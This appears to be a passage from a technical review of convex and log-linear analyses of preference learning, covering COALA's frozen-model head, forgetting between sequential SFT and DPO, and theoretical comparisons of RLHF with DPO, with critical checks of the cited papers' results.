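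Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply the reformulation to preference data. Their method, COALA, freezes all the language model's weights and trains a small two-layer network, or head, on the model's last hidden state, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B.

Training has two stages. In the first, the head learns to classify responses as preferred or rejected by solving the convex program with squared loss and sampled patterns. The solver, CRONOS, uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM gives separate copies of the variables to the data fit, the penalty and the constraints, solves the resulting easier subproblems in turn, and pushes the copies towards agreement. The error of the averaged solution after $K$ rounds is of order $1/K$. Slides for the conference talk, titled *COALA* (2026), describe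 earlier applications of CRONOS to language models as GPT-2 scale.

In the second stage, COALA freezes the head's first layer, $\Theta_1$, and retrains its output weights, $\theta_2$, with the logistic loss

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\beta\,\ell\;\theta_2\cdot(\Theta_1 f)_+ +\gamma\big)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the language model's hidden state, $\ell$ is $1$ for preferred and $-1$ for rejected, $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU, and $\gamma$ is a margin. This is logistic regression in $\theta_2$, so it is convex.

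The second stage is convex because its inputs are fixed, regardless of how $\Theta_1$ was produced. The ReLU reformulation matters only in the first stage, which minimises a different loss. Each stage can reach its own global optimum, but the theory does not show that the two together find the best two-layer head for the logistic loss. Feng and Pilanci prove a $1/k^2$ convergence rate for the second stage with accelerated gradient descent, but their algorithm uses AdamW.

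Their comparison of solvers comes closest to testing the benefit of convexity directly. On the three largest models, first-stage classification accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points higher with CRONOS than with ordinary AdamW training. On the two smallest, the results were closer, and AdamW was more accurate once. Some of CRONOS's advantage may come from poor AdamW settings. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, AdamW's accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing, compared with 58% for CRONOS.

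### Where COALA's responses come from

In COALA's loss, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a preference label, although the notation suggests that COALA trains a policy. Feng and Pilanci state that it is a preference score, separate from the frozen model's distribution over text. Training the head therefore leaves that distribution unchanged, and the benchmark responses have to come from somewhere else.

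They come from guided decoding. The frozen model proposes likely next tokens, and the head scores the text so far with each candidate added. The decoder rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, uses them to reweight the model's probabilities, and samples a token. It applies this guidance every five tokens. (Another passage in the same appendix instead describes choosing the highest-scoring candidate.)

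The convexity theorems do not cover this procedure. To sample exactly from the KL-penalised optimum, a decoder would weight each candidate token by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's possible completions of the response. COALA's decoder instead scores unfinished text with a head trained on preference pairs of complete responses. Rescaling also stretches the scores to the full range even when the head gives the candidates nearly equal scores. The guidance strength and the interval between guided tokens are additional hyperparameters, which weakens the claim that COALA has almost none.

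### Benchmarks, compute and human judgements

The table compares COALA with DPO and with the SFT models that both started from. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response to a fixed reference model's, adjusted for length. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores responses out of 10. EduFeedback is a set of synthetic tutoring conversations that Feng and Pilanci created.

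| Model and preference data | AlpacaEval 2, % (SFT / DPO / COALA) | MT-Bench (SFT / DPO / COALA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EduFeedback | 10.9 / 40.7 / 40.9 | 7.9 / 7.9 / 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 7.4 / 18.9 / 20.6 | 5.0 / 3.9 / 6.1 |
| Dolphin-7B, EduFeedback | 17.4 / 34.7 / 40.8 | 8.3 / 8.3 / 8.1 |
| Dolphin-7B, UltraFeedback | 14.9 / 26.4 / 31.6 | 2.7 / 4.4 / 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B, EduFeedback | 6.8 / 24.2 / 24.6 | 8.1 / 6.1 / 6.9 |
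| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 6.2 / 17.7 / 20.8 | 3.6 / 1.9 / 3.5 |

COALA matches or beats DPO in every AlpacaEval comparison here, but its improvement over SFT differs between AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. With Llama-3.1-8B and EduFeedback, its AlpacaEval win rate is almost four times that of SFT, while its MT-Bench score is 0.1 points higher. With Mistral-7B and the same data, it scores lower than SFT on MT-Bench.

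According to the appendix, scores are averages over twenty questions per judge. On a test that small, one changed verdict moves a simple win rate by 5 points. The spreads reported across three runs, often below half a point, are therefore weak evidence of whether the ranking would hold on other questions.

The ablations vary the solver and the starting model but not the decoder, so it is also unclear how much of the gain over SFT comes from the head and how much from the decoding method. Two useful controls would be to run the same guided decoding with a randomly initialised head and to add guidance to the DPO model.

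The EduFeedback labels measure something narrower than human preference. The preferred response is the tutor's immediate reply to the student, and the rejected response is the tutor's next reply, which often answers a later question. In one example, the student asks how Baroque music differs from Romantic music, and the rejected response is about the history of conducting. Feng and Pilanci call this labelling rule a domain-specific heuristic for directness and use it only for this dataset.

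The paper reports that on EduFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B, COALA used 1,805 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), 17.6% of the 10,253 that DPO used. If these figures exclude the initial SFT run, which took 2,851 TFLOPs, including it for both methods raises the ratio to about 36%. COALA also ran on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while DPO used a 40 GB data-centre card.

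Most of COALA's compute saving probably comes from freezing the model. DPO runs each response forward through the policy and the reference model, then backward through the policy. COALA needs only one forward pass to extract the features. By the usual rule, a backward pass takes as much compute as one to two forward passes, depending on how many weights are trained, so freezing alone would cut training compute to between a quarter and a third of DPO's. A nonconvex head on frozen features would save about as much. Guided decoding also adds compute at generation time, which the training figures leave out. With five candidates scored every five tokens, it roughly doubles the number of tokens the model processes.

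Feng and Pilanci also ran a double-blind study with 107 people, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry. Participants saw four responses from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and picked the most helpful answer to a study question or the most positive film review.

| Task | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study questions | 39.1% ± 9.2 | 28.8% ± 8.6 | 15.5% ± 6.8 | 16.6% ± 7.1 |
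| Film reviews | 42.7% ± 9.4 | 24.8% ± 8.2 | 20.1% ± 7.6 | 12.4% ± 6.2 |

ORPO is a preference-learning method that, like COALA, has no reference model. COALA came first on both tasks, but on the study questions its 95% interval overlaps DPO's. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the number of participants. Each task had only 25 questions, and COALA's share of the vote varied from 30% to 66% on the published examples, so a different set of questions could have changed the result noticeably.

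Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing the model limits what COALA can learn. They expect it to do worse where the hidden states lack the information needed to tell good responses from bad ones, or where the task requires a deeper change in how the model writes. A convex solver can find the best weights for the frozen features, but it cannot add information they lack. Missing information may explain the 58% accuracy on UltraFeedback, although a better head might extract more from the same features.

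## Forgetting when supervised fine-tuning and preference learning run in sequence

Developers usually run SFT and DPO one after the other, and the second stage can undo part of what the first achieved, which researchers call forgetting. For a log-linear policy, the SFT and DPO losses are both convex, so any weighted average of them is also convex, and training in sequence can be compared with training on the average. Fernando and colleagues make this comparison in two theorems, a negative result about sequential training and a positive result about an alternative.

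### A lower bound and an upper bound

For a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mixed objective is

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta).$$

A policy's gap is the amount by which its $f_\lambda$ exceeds the lowest attainable value. If $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the gap is zero, no other weights can lower one loss without raising the other. Both theorems assume a log-linear policy with bounded features and a reference policy of the same form.

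The sequential method takes $T$ gradient steps on DPO and then $T$ on SFT. The negative theorem states that on some datasets the method's expected gap stays above a positive constant, however large $T$ is.

At each iteration, the alternative, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. The average step follows the gradient of $f_\lambda$, so ALRIGHT is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the mixture, but it doesn't have to compute both losses at every step. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the expected gap of the final weights is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million shrinks $\log T/\sqrt T$ by a factor of about 6.7.

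The negative theorem carries over to language models better than ALRIGHT's guarantee does. The guarantee requires convexity everywhere, but the DPO loss isn't convex on responses of several tokens, even when only the output layer is trained. The bound also contains the distance to a minimiser of $f_\lambda$, so a finite minimiser must exist. The negative theorem needs only a single example, which can be built with one-token responses. But it shows only that bad datasets exist, not how common they are.

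### The proof with one weight

The example has one preference pair and one SFT target, for different prompts. Each prompt has two possible responses, and each response has a single number as its feature. The preferred response has feature −1 and the rejected one −0.5. The SFT target has feature 1 and its alternative 0.5. Raising the only weight, $\theta$, therefore makes the SFT target more likely and the preferred response less likely. The losses are

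$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

DPO lowers $\theta$ at every point, and SFT raises it. In the equal mixture, $\lambda=0.5$, their gradients cancel where $5+\theta/2=-\theta/2$, which gives $\theta=-5$. Both losses are then $\log(1+e^{2.5})\approx2.579$, so the mixed loss has the same value.

The two curves are mirror images about $\theta=-5$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, whose mirror image is $-10$. If the DPO phase pushes $\theta$ below $-10$, the SFT phase starts higher up its own curve than DPO did, and the same number of steps moves $\theta$ back at least as far as DPO moved it, so it must end at $\theta\ge0$. At $\theta=0$ the mixture is $\tfrac12(5.007+0.693)=2.850$, so the gap is 0.271, and it grows as $\theta$ increases.

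The paper gives this number as 0.2568, although its formula gives 0.271. It also states that the reference policy has weight $-5$, but with $\beta=1$ the constants in its losses correspond to $-10$. Neither slip changes the conclusion. With a reference weight of $-5$, the same argument gives a gap of at least 0.134.

The table shows how the example evolves with exact gradients and very small steps. Each phase lasts 100 units of training time (the number of steps times the step size).

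| Stage | $\theta$ | Probability of preferred response | Probability of SFT target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.271 |
| End of DPO | −15.7 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 1.371 |
| 22 units into SFT | −5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0 |
| End of SFT | 5.3 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 1.291 |

With only one weight, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so no policy in this model does well on both prompts. The optimal compromise gives the SFT target a probability of only 7.6%. It favours the preferred response because DPO measures progress from the reference policy, which already produces that response 99.3% of the time. A policy with a gap of zero achieves the best available compromise between the losses, but it can still perform poorly.

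The printed proof covers only $\lambda=0.5$, though the theorem is stated for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.33, the best compromise is at a positive $\theta$, so knowing that training ends at $\theta\ge0$ is not enough to prove the theorem. The theorem is still true, because the final $\theta$ keeps growing as the phases get longer. With 1,000 units per phase, the gap at $\lambda=0.5$ is 2.65.

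### Stopping early and changing the order

The SFT phase passes through the optimum after 22 units. If it stopped there, the sequential method would have no gap, so the example depends on two equally long phases that both run well past the optimum. The stopping rule has to track the DPO loss as well as the SFT loss, because the SFT loss keeps falling beyond the optimum. Waiting for the SFT loss to drop below 0.05, for example, would take $\theta$ to 5.9.

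With more weights, the path usually misses the optimum, though sometimes not by much. Take two quadratic losses,

$$f_1=\tfrac12\big(\theta_1^2+4\theta_2^2\big),\qquad f_2=\tfrac12\big(4(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2\big).$$

The equal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is lowest at $(0.8, 0.2)$. Gradient descent on $f_2$ from the minimum of $f_1$ starts and ends with a gap of 0.85, but the gap falls as low as 0.014 in between. Stopping there would remove about 98% of the forgetting.

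Most developers run the stages in the opposite order, with SFT first. The one-weight example shows forgetting in this order too. Starting from $\theta=0$, 100 units of SFT raise the target's probability from 50% to 95.8%. With $\beta=1$ and the SFT model as the reference policy, DPO then starts from a margin of zero, just as SFT did. It follows the same curve in the opposite direction, so another 100 units return the probability to exactly 50%. DPO's implicit KL penalty does not prevent this because, as Fernando and colleagues explain, it restrains the policy on the preference data, which has a different distribution from the SFT data.

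### MAXRIGHT aims at a different point

Fernando and colleagues also propose MAXRIGHT, which uses the current losses to choose the objective for each step instead of choosing at random. It compares $\lambda(f_{\text{DPO}}-f^*_{\text{DPO}})$ with $(1-\lambda)(f_{\text{SFT}}-f^*_{\text{SFT}})$ and takes a step on the objective with the larger value. The starred values are the lowest losses that separate training on each objective can reach.

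The paper proves no convergence theorem for MAXRIGHT, and a theorem that the mixture's gap converges to zero would be false. In the one-weight example with $\lambda=0.75$, MAXRIGHT settles at $\theta\approx-8.0$, where the two weighted losses are equal. The mixture is lowest at $\theta\approx-11.4$. Its value where MAXRIGHT settles is 0.27 higher, which happens to be about the size of the gap in the negative theorem.

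MAXRIGHT in effect minimises the larger of the two weighted losses. If the losses are convex and measured exactly, always taking a gradient step on the larger one is a standard subgradient method with known guarantees, so it should be possible to prove a theorem about this other objective. In practice, MAXRIGHT measures the losses on small batches, and noise can make it pick the smaller one.

### When one set of weights can satisfy both objectives

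A large model has many weights, and the two datasets may not conflict. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this case with two weights and report that sequential training misses a region that is good for both objectives. The features they print don't produce that result, because the DPO loss falls as $\theta_1+\theta_2$ rises and the SFT loss falls as $\theta_1$ rises, so every SFT gradient step also lowers the DPO loss.

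Forgetting is nevertheless possible when the objectives are compatible. Let $d_1$ be the feature difference that DPO wants to score highly and $d_2$ the one that SFT wants to score highly, both of length 1, with $d_1\cdot d_2=-c$. Unless $c=1$, the weights $d_1+d_2$ give both a positive score. Now start from zero weights, with a reference policy that also has zero weights and $\beta=1$, and run two long phases of equal length $T$, DPO first. Each phase raises its own margin to about $\log T$. To get there, the SFT phase has to move a distance of about $(1+c)\log T$ along $d_2$, and each unit of that costs DPO $c$ units of margin. DPO is left with

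$$\text{final DPO margin} \approx (1-c-c^2)\,\log T .$$

At $c=0.5$ the margin is $0.25\log T$, which still grows with $T$, so DPO's loss still goes to zero, but more slowly. At $c=0.8$ the margin is $-0.44\log T$, and the model ends up ranking the rejected response higher even though some weights satisfy both objectives. The sign changes at $c\approx0.618$. SFT doesn't affect DPO if the feature differences are orthogonal, and helps it if they point in similar directions.

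Forgetting behaves differently in linear regression. Fernando and colleagues contrast their losses with the quadratic losses in earlier work by Ding and colleagues, whose updates are much easier to follow. Suppose each of two regression tasks prescribes the score along one direction, and some weights fit both. Training on a task to zero error projects the weights onto that task's solutions, and a projection never moves them further from a shared solution. Let $\kappa$ be the cosine between the two directions and $R$ the initial distance to a shared solution. After both tasks, the squared error on the first is at most $\kappa^2(1-\kappa^2)R^2$, and so never more than $R^2/4$. Forgetting is worst at 45 degrees and absent when the directions are opposite, because two compatible regression tasks along opposite directions are the same task. For logistic losses, opposite directions are the worst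 case, so a bound from regression is of little use for SFT and DPO.

Alternating between the tasks undoes the forgetting in the regression case, since each further projection multiplies the distance to the nearest shared solution by $|\kappa|$. *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting* proves guarantees for repeated passes over a list of general convex losses, and these cover the final weights as well as the average of the weights over training. It also analyses a version with a penalty at every stage for moving away from the previous weights, and gives a lower bound on the regularisation needed to avoid forgetting.

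Some convex models rest on assumptions that make forgetting unavoidable. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) assumes smooth, strongly convex losses and proves that differences between the tasks' optima cause forgetting. If the first loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and the two optima are a distance $D$ apart, then finishing at the second optimum leaves the first loss at least $\mu D^2/2$ above its minimum. But strong convexity gives each task exactly one optimum. If there are more weights than examples, as in most language-model fine-tuning, each task may have a huge set of solutions, and those sets may overlap.

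### Pythia and Llama

Fernando and colleagues tested their methods on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. They trained both with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For SFT they used 24,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. For preference learning they used 8,000 pairs for Pythia and 6,000 for Llama from RM-HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons.

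The Pythia runs test the theorem most directly because they measure the SFT and DPO losses themselves. In both orders, sequential training favoured the objective used last, as the convex model predicts. With DPO first, it ended up biased towards SFT, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. With SFT first, it reached a lower DPO loss than the joint methods but generally a worse trade-off between the two losses.

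For Llama, SFT came before DPO. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the model's answer over the preferred response in the preference dataset. "Mix" uses the weighted average of both losses at every step. The weight $\lambda$ applies to the joint methods, and the numbers of SFT and DPO epochs apply to the sequential one.

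| Measure | $\lambda$ | SFT + DPO epochs | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, % | 0.25 | 3 + 1 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU, % | 0.5 | 2 + 2 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU, % | 0.75 | 1 + 3 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate, % | 0.25 | 3 + 1 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate, % | 0.5 | 2 + 2 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
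| Win rate, % | 0.75 | 1 + 3 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

The paper describes ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT as consistently better than the baselines on MMLU, but the table doesn't support this. Sequential training scores higher than MAXRIGHT in the first row, ALRIGHT in the second and Mix in the third. Most of the differences are small. With about 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. ALRIGHT's lead of 2.8 points in the third row is much larger than that error, while its deficit in the second row is only 0.15 points.

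The win rates differ far more, by 20 to 30 points, and sequential training did badly on the prompts from the preference dataset. This is surprising because DPO came last in the sequential runs, so the convex model predicts that the preference objective should do well and SFT should suffer. The likely explanation is that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favours the long, organised answers that Alpaca-GPT4 teaches, and DPO on the human comparisons moved the model away from them. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model mentioned lures, hooks, "stuff" and maybe a worm, while the other three gave full lists of fishing gear. If so, the model did forget its SFT stage, and the win rate measures how much of the SFT style survived more than preference learning.

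The comparison is also hard to interpret because only the joint runs had a stopping rule. They stopped once they reached a reference trade-off that Fernando and colleagues had computed in advance. In the one-weight example, a rule like that would have removed the gap entirely. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of alternating from the benefit of stopping in time. The obvious control would be a sequential run that monitored both losses and stopped at the best point.

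Mix took up to 53% longer than sequential training on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training, and sometimes less. In return for the extra time, each Mix step uses gradients from both datasets, whereas an ALRIGHT step uses a gradient from only one. MAXRIGHT kept its running time low by evaluating both losses only every ten steps and using old values in between. When Fernando and colleagues increased the interval to 1,000 steps on Pythia, the model swung back and forth between the objectives, much as it does in sequential training.

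### How much do language models forget?

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classes the forgetting in Fernando and colleagues' experiments, about 2% on MMLU, as low. It finds far less forgetting in widely used post-training pipelines than the literature on continual learning suggests. One study in that literature found MMLU losses of around 10% after continual fine-tuning, with greater losses in larger models.

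The convex model is consistent with both findings, since forgetting in it depends on how strongly the objectives conflict and how long the second phase lasts. Continual-learning tests often train a language model on a series of narrow tasks, whereas a developer's pipeline uses broader data and usually includes a check of general benchmarks before release. The convex model does not predict that larger networks forget more. If anything, extra features make it easier to satisfy both objectives.

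Researchers therefore need to measure whether the objectives conflict, and the evidence from Fernando and colleagues' datasets is weak. They matched SFT prompts with the most similar preference prompts and found cosine similarities of about 0.57 to 0.78, which seemed to come mostly from sentence structure. For some of these pairs, the preferred response and the SFT target had almost nothing in common. Fernando and colleagues suggest this might indicate conflicting labels, but different questions normally have different answers. Measuring the angle between the two losses' gradients would be a more direct test.

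Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* whether later training degrades earlier preferences uniformly or in a way that depends on how the objectives are related. They run DPO on one preference objective after another in four settings, including one where the data conflict, one where several attributes of a response interact and one with a strong safety signal. In the log-linear model, forgetting depends on the angle between feature differences, so it can be severe, absent or negative.

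Joint training does not remove a real conflict. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, mixing mathematics, coding and agentic tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some of these abilities at the expense of others. The survey gives this as one reason developers now train a specialist for each domain and then distil the specialists into one model, using responses that the combined model generates itself. In the one-weight example, ALRIGHT finds the best compromise, but it still fails on the SFT prompt 92% of the time, and only a model with more usable features could do better.

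Some apparent forgetting may also leave the underlying ability intact. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites an earlier study which concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it is facing and does not erase its capabilities. If so, a little retraining should restore the ability. In the one-weight example, retraining instead takes longer than the original training. DPO first needs 24 units of training time to bring its loss down to $\log 2$, but it needs 35 after the SFT phase because $\theta$ starts further away. With only one weight, the model cannot retain an ability that it isn't using.

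### Why on-policy training forgets less

SFT targets usually come from people or another model, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy trains on responses it samples itself, called on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that models forget less when trained with online reinforcement learning than with SFT.

A calculation over all possible policies suggests why. Many policies answer a given prompt correctly every time. The one with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy is the initial policy restricted to its correct responses, and its divergence is $\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the initial success rate. If the model starts out correct half the time, this is 0.69. SFT on a single written answer instead moves all the probability to that answer. If the model initially gave it a probability of $10^{-20}$, which is not unusual for a response of a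 few dozen tokens, the divergence is 46, so SFT changes the distribution far more even though both policies answer the prompt correctly.

This is exact only on the new prompts, and only when the response probabilities can vary freely. How a change on new prompts affects old ones depends on the features or the network, so experiments are needed to establish the link to forgetting.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) treat a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. They prove that SFT's objective makes the old part collapse, while the reversed KL divergence used in reinforcement learning preserves it, with forgetting limited by how much the two parts overlap. A simplified version shows what drives the collapse. If the old part has weight $\alpha$ and the data come only from the new part, the SFT loss is

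$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\log\big[(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)+\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}(y)\big].$$

This loss is convex in $\alpha$ and has its minimum at $\alpha=0$. The optimiser minimises it correctly, but the loss contains nothing about the old behaviour. In the simplified version, adding old examples to the SFT data would keep $\alpha$ above zero. A KL-penalised reward also includes the old behaviour, through the reference policy. So part of reinforcement learning's advantage here comes from what the target contains rather than from the direction of the KL divergence.

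Correct demonstrations can cause forgetting through their wording alone. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this for classification with a linear softmax policy that outputs a single token. Suppose a correct answer has two wordings that start out equally likely. The exact policy gradient raises a correct wording's logit in proportion to its probability, so the two logits rise together and stay equal. SFT on data that use only one wording raises that wording's logit and lowers the other's. Because the weights are shared, fitting the style can also shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

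That result comes from the same kind of model as Fernando and colleagues' theorems, but it does not require a conflict over the right answer. It assumes a symmetric starting point and exact gradients, and the paper bounds how far random prompt sampling moves reinforcement learning off the symmetric path. A pretrained language model rarely assigns equal probability to two wordings, so the result is more useful for suggesting a mechanism in real models than for predicting their behaviour.

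There is also an argument that avoids convexity. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the damage from each step in three moves:

- The rise in the old task's loss is at most the largest change in the log-probability of any response.
- That change is at most a constant times the learning rate times the size of the gradient on the new data.
- The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the new data's current loss.

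Forgetting per step is therefore at most of order $\eta\sqrt{\ell}$, for learning rate $\eta$ and current loss $\ell$. This assumes bounded inputs, bounded weights and activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives, conditions a transformer can meet. The bound is consistent with the on-policy results, since a model's own responses tend to have a low loss. It is about 2.6 times as large for a target token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.5. The bound adds up over thousands of steps, and its constants may be enormous for a real network. It gives a reason to take smaller steps on high-loss data, but because it is only an upper bound, it can't establish that a given run will forget.

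### Learning rates and long pretraining

In a convex problem, the learning rate mostly affects how fast training converges. For linear regression with many solutions, gradient descent with any stable step size converges to the solution nearest the starting point, so a smaller step size would not reduce forgetting once training has converged.

In language models, however, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that SFT with large and small learning rates can reach the same SFT loss and still produce qualitatively different models. It cites earlier evidence that low learning rates partly prevent forgetting. Models pretrained for longer can also become more fragile under SFT, which the paper connects to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Sharpness tends to grow during training, and in a sharper model the same fine-tuning more easily overwrites old features.

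The paper supports this account with a diagonal network, in which each input is multiplied by its own product of weights, as in the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$. In this network, the curvature at a perfect solution depends on which solution training has reached. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of $(ab-1)^2$ is 4 at $(1,1)$ and about 200 at $(10,0.1)$, although both settings compute the same function. A step size of 0.1 is therefore stable at the first setting but unstable at the second. A log-linear policy cannot reproduce this, because the data and the policy's probabilities determine its Hessian, so two checkpoints that behave identically have the same curvature.

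## What log-linear models predict about preference learning

For a log-linear policy, DPO is a logistic regression, and statisticians have long known how much data a logistic regression needs. Theorists have used that knowledge to predict when a separate reward model is worth training and how much fresh data from the current policy helps. The log-linear model also explains why DPO can make preferred responses less likely.

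### Is a separate reward model worth training?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared RLHF with DPO on $n$ preference pairs labelled according to the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The policy is log-linear with $d_P$ features, which can express everything the reward features can, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. Leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features, their bounds on the shortfall from the KL-penalised optimum are of order

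$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

In DPO, the margin is $\beta$ times a linear function of the weights, so logistic regression estimates the weights with a squared error of order $d_P/(\beta^2n)$. The objective is curved near its optimum, so the shortfall is about $\beta$ times that squared error, which gives DPO's bound. For RLHF, the proof bounds the shortfall by the unsquared error in the reward, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

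The KL-penalised optimum also earns less reward than the best policy. RLHF can reduce this gap by lowering $\beta$, but DPO's bound grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a bound of the same order. With 60,000 pairs, 100 reward features and 4,096 policy features, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.04 for RLHF and 0.26 for DPO. At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, DPO's bound is 0.68, which is a weak guarantee for a reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

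If RLHF and DPO use the same features, they return the same policy, assuming a unique minimiser that the limits on the weights don't exclude. Both fit a weighted sum of the same feature differences to the same labels with the same loss. If the reward model's weights are $w$, both end at $\theta_{\text{ref}}+w/\beta$, the KL-penalised optimum given earlier. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the two methods need equally many samples in this model. Nika and colleagues conclude that when $d_R=d_P=d$, RLHF has the smaller gap if $n<d$, and DPO has the smaller gap if $n$ is much larger than $d$. When the features are the same, these different rates come from different ways of bounding one quantity. Both bounds exceed 1 when $n<d$, so they rule out nothing in that range.

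The prediction that still holds is that a reward model needs less data when it uses fewer features than the policy ($d_R<d_P$). For example, someone who knows that only 100 features affect the reward can restrict the reward model to those features. Restricting DPO's updates to the same 100 features would give DPO the same advantage.

Nika and colleagues also prove that gradient descent converges exponentially fast for both methods, but the exponents are tiny. With $n=60{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, cutting the error bound tenfold takes about 138,000 steps for the reward model and 1.4 million for DPO, and each step uses the whole dataset. Developers usually stop DPO after a few passes through the data, so these rates can't explain why it works in practice. Nika and colleagues report no experiments and call for a large-scale empirical test.

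### When the true reward is out of reach

If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, and the best weighted sum is off by up to $\varepsilon$, RLHF's bound gains a term $2\varepsilon$ that more data cannot remove. For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove that the extra term is at most the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a multiple of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy of any kind. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can make DPO's error vanish, if the divergence stays bounded.

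That condition is stronger than it looks. By the identity used earlier to find the KL-penalised optimum, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$ equals the amount by which $\pi_{\theta^*}$ falls short of $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective. As $\beta$ goes to zero, this shortfall tends to the difference in expected reward between the best log-linear policy and the best possible policy. That difference is zero only if a log-linear policy can earn the maximum reward, in which case the policy class was barely misspecified.

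Shi and colleagues drop the linear assumptions and compare the two methods by the KL-penalised true reward each achieves with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF does better in the bottom left cell because it optimises the right objective within the limits of the policy class. DPO instead finds the policy in that class that best fits the labels, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, doesn't always close this gap.

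To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on safety preferences, with another model's score as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. Online DPO beat RLHF when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last layer and output head. Both results match the table. Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies with the same pattern, including Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper, where DPO beat PPO with what Shi and colleagues consider a weak reward model.

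### A convex problem with the wrong answer

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can do badly when the policy class is too small. Every policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They prove that DPO picks the policy whose implied reward gives preference probabilities closest to the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. If no policy in the class implies the true reward, the policy DPO picks depends on those frequencies.

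The example has one prompt, three responses and one weight. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the features are 1, −1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. With $\beta=1$, DPO fits the labels perfectly at $\theta=1$ when comparing the first response with the third, at $\theta=-0.5$ when comparing the first with the second, and at $\theta=-2$ when comparing the second with the third, so no single weight fits all three comparisons.

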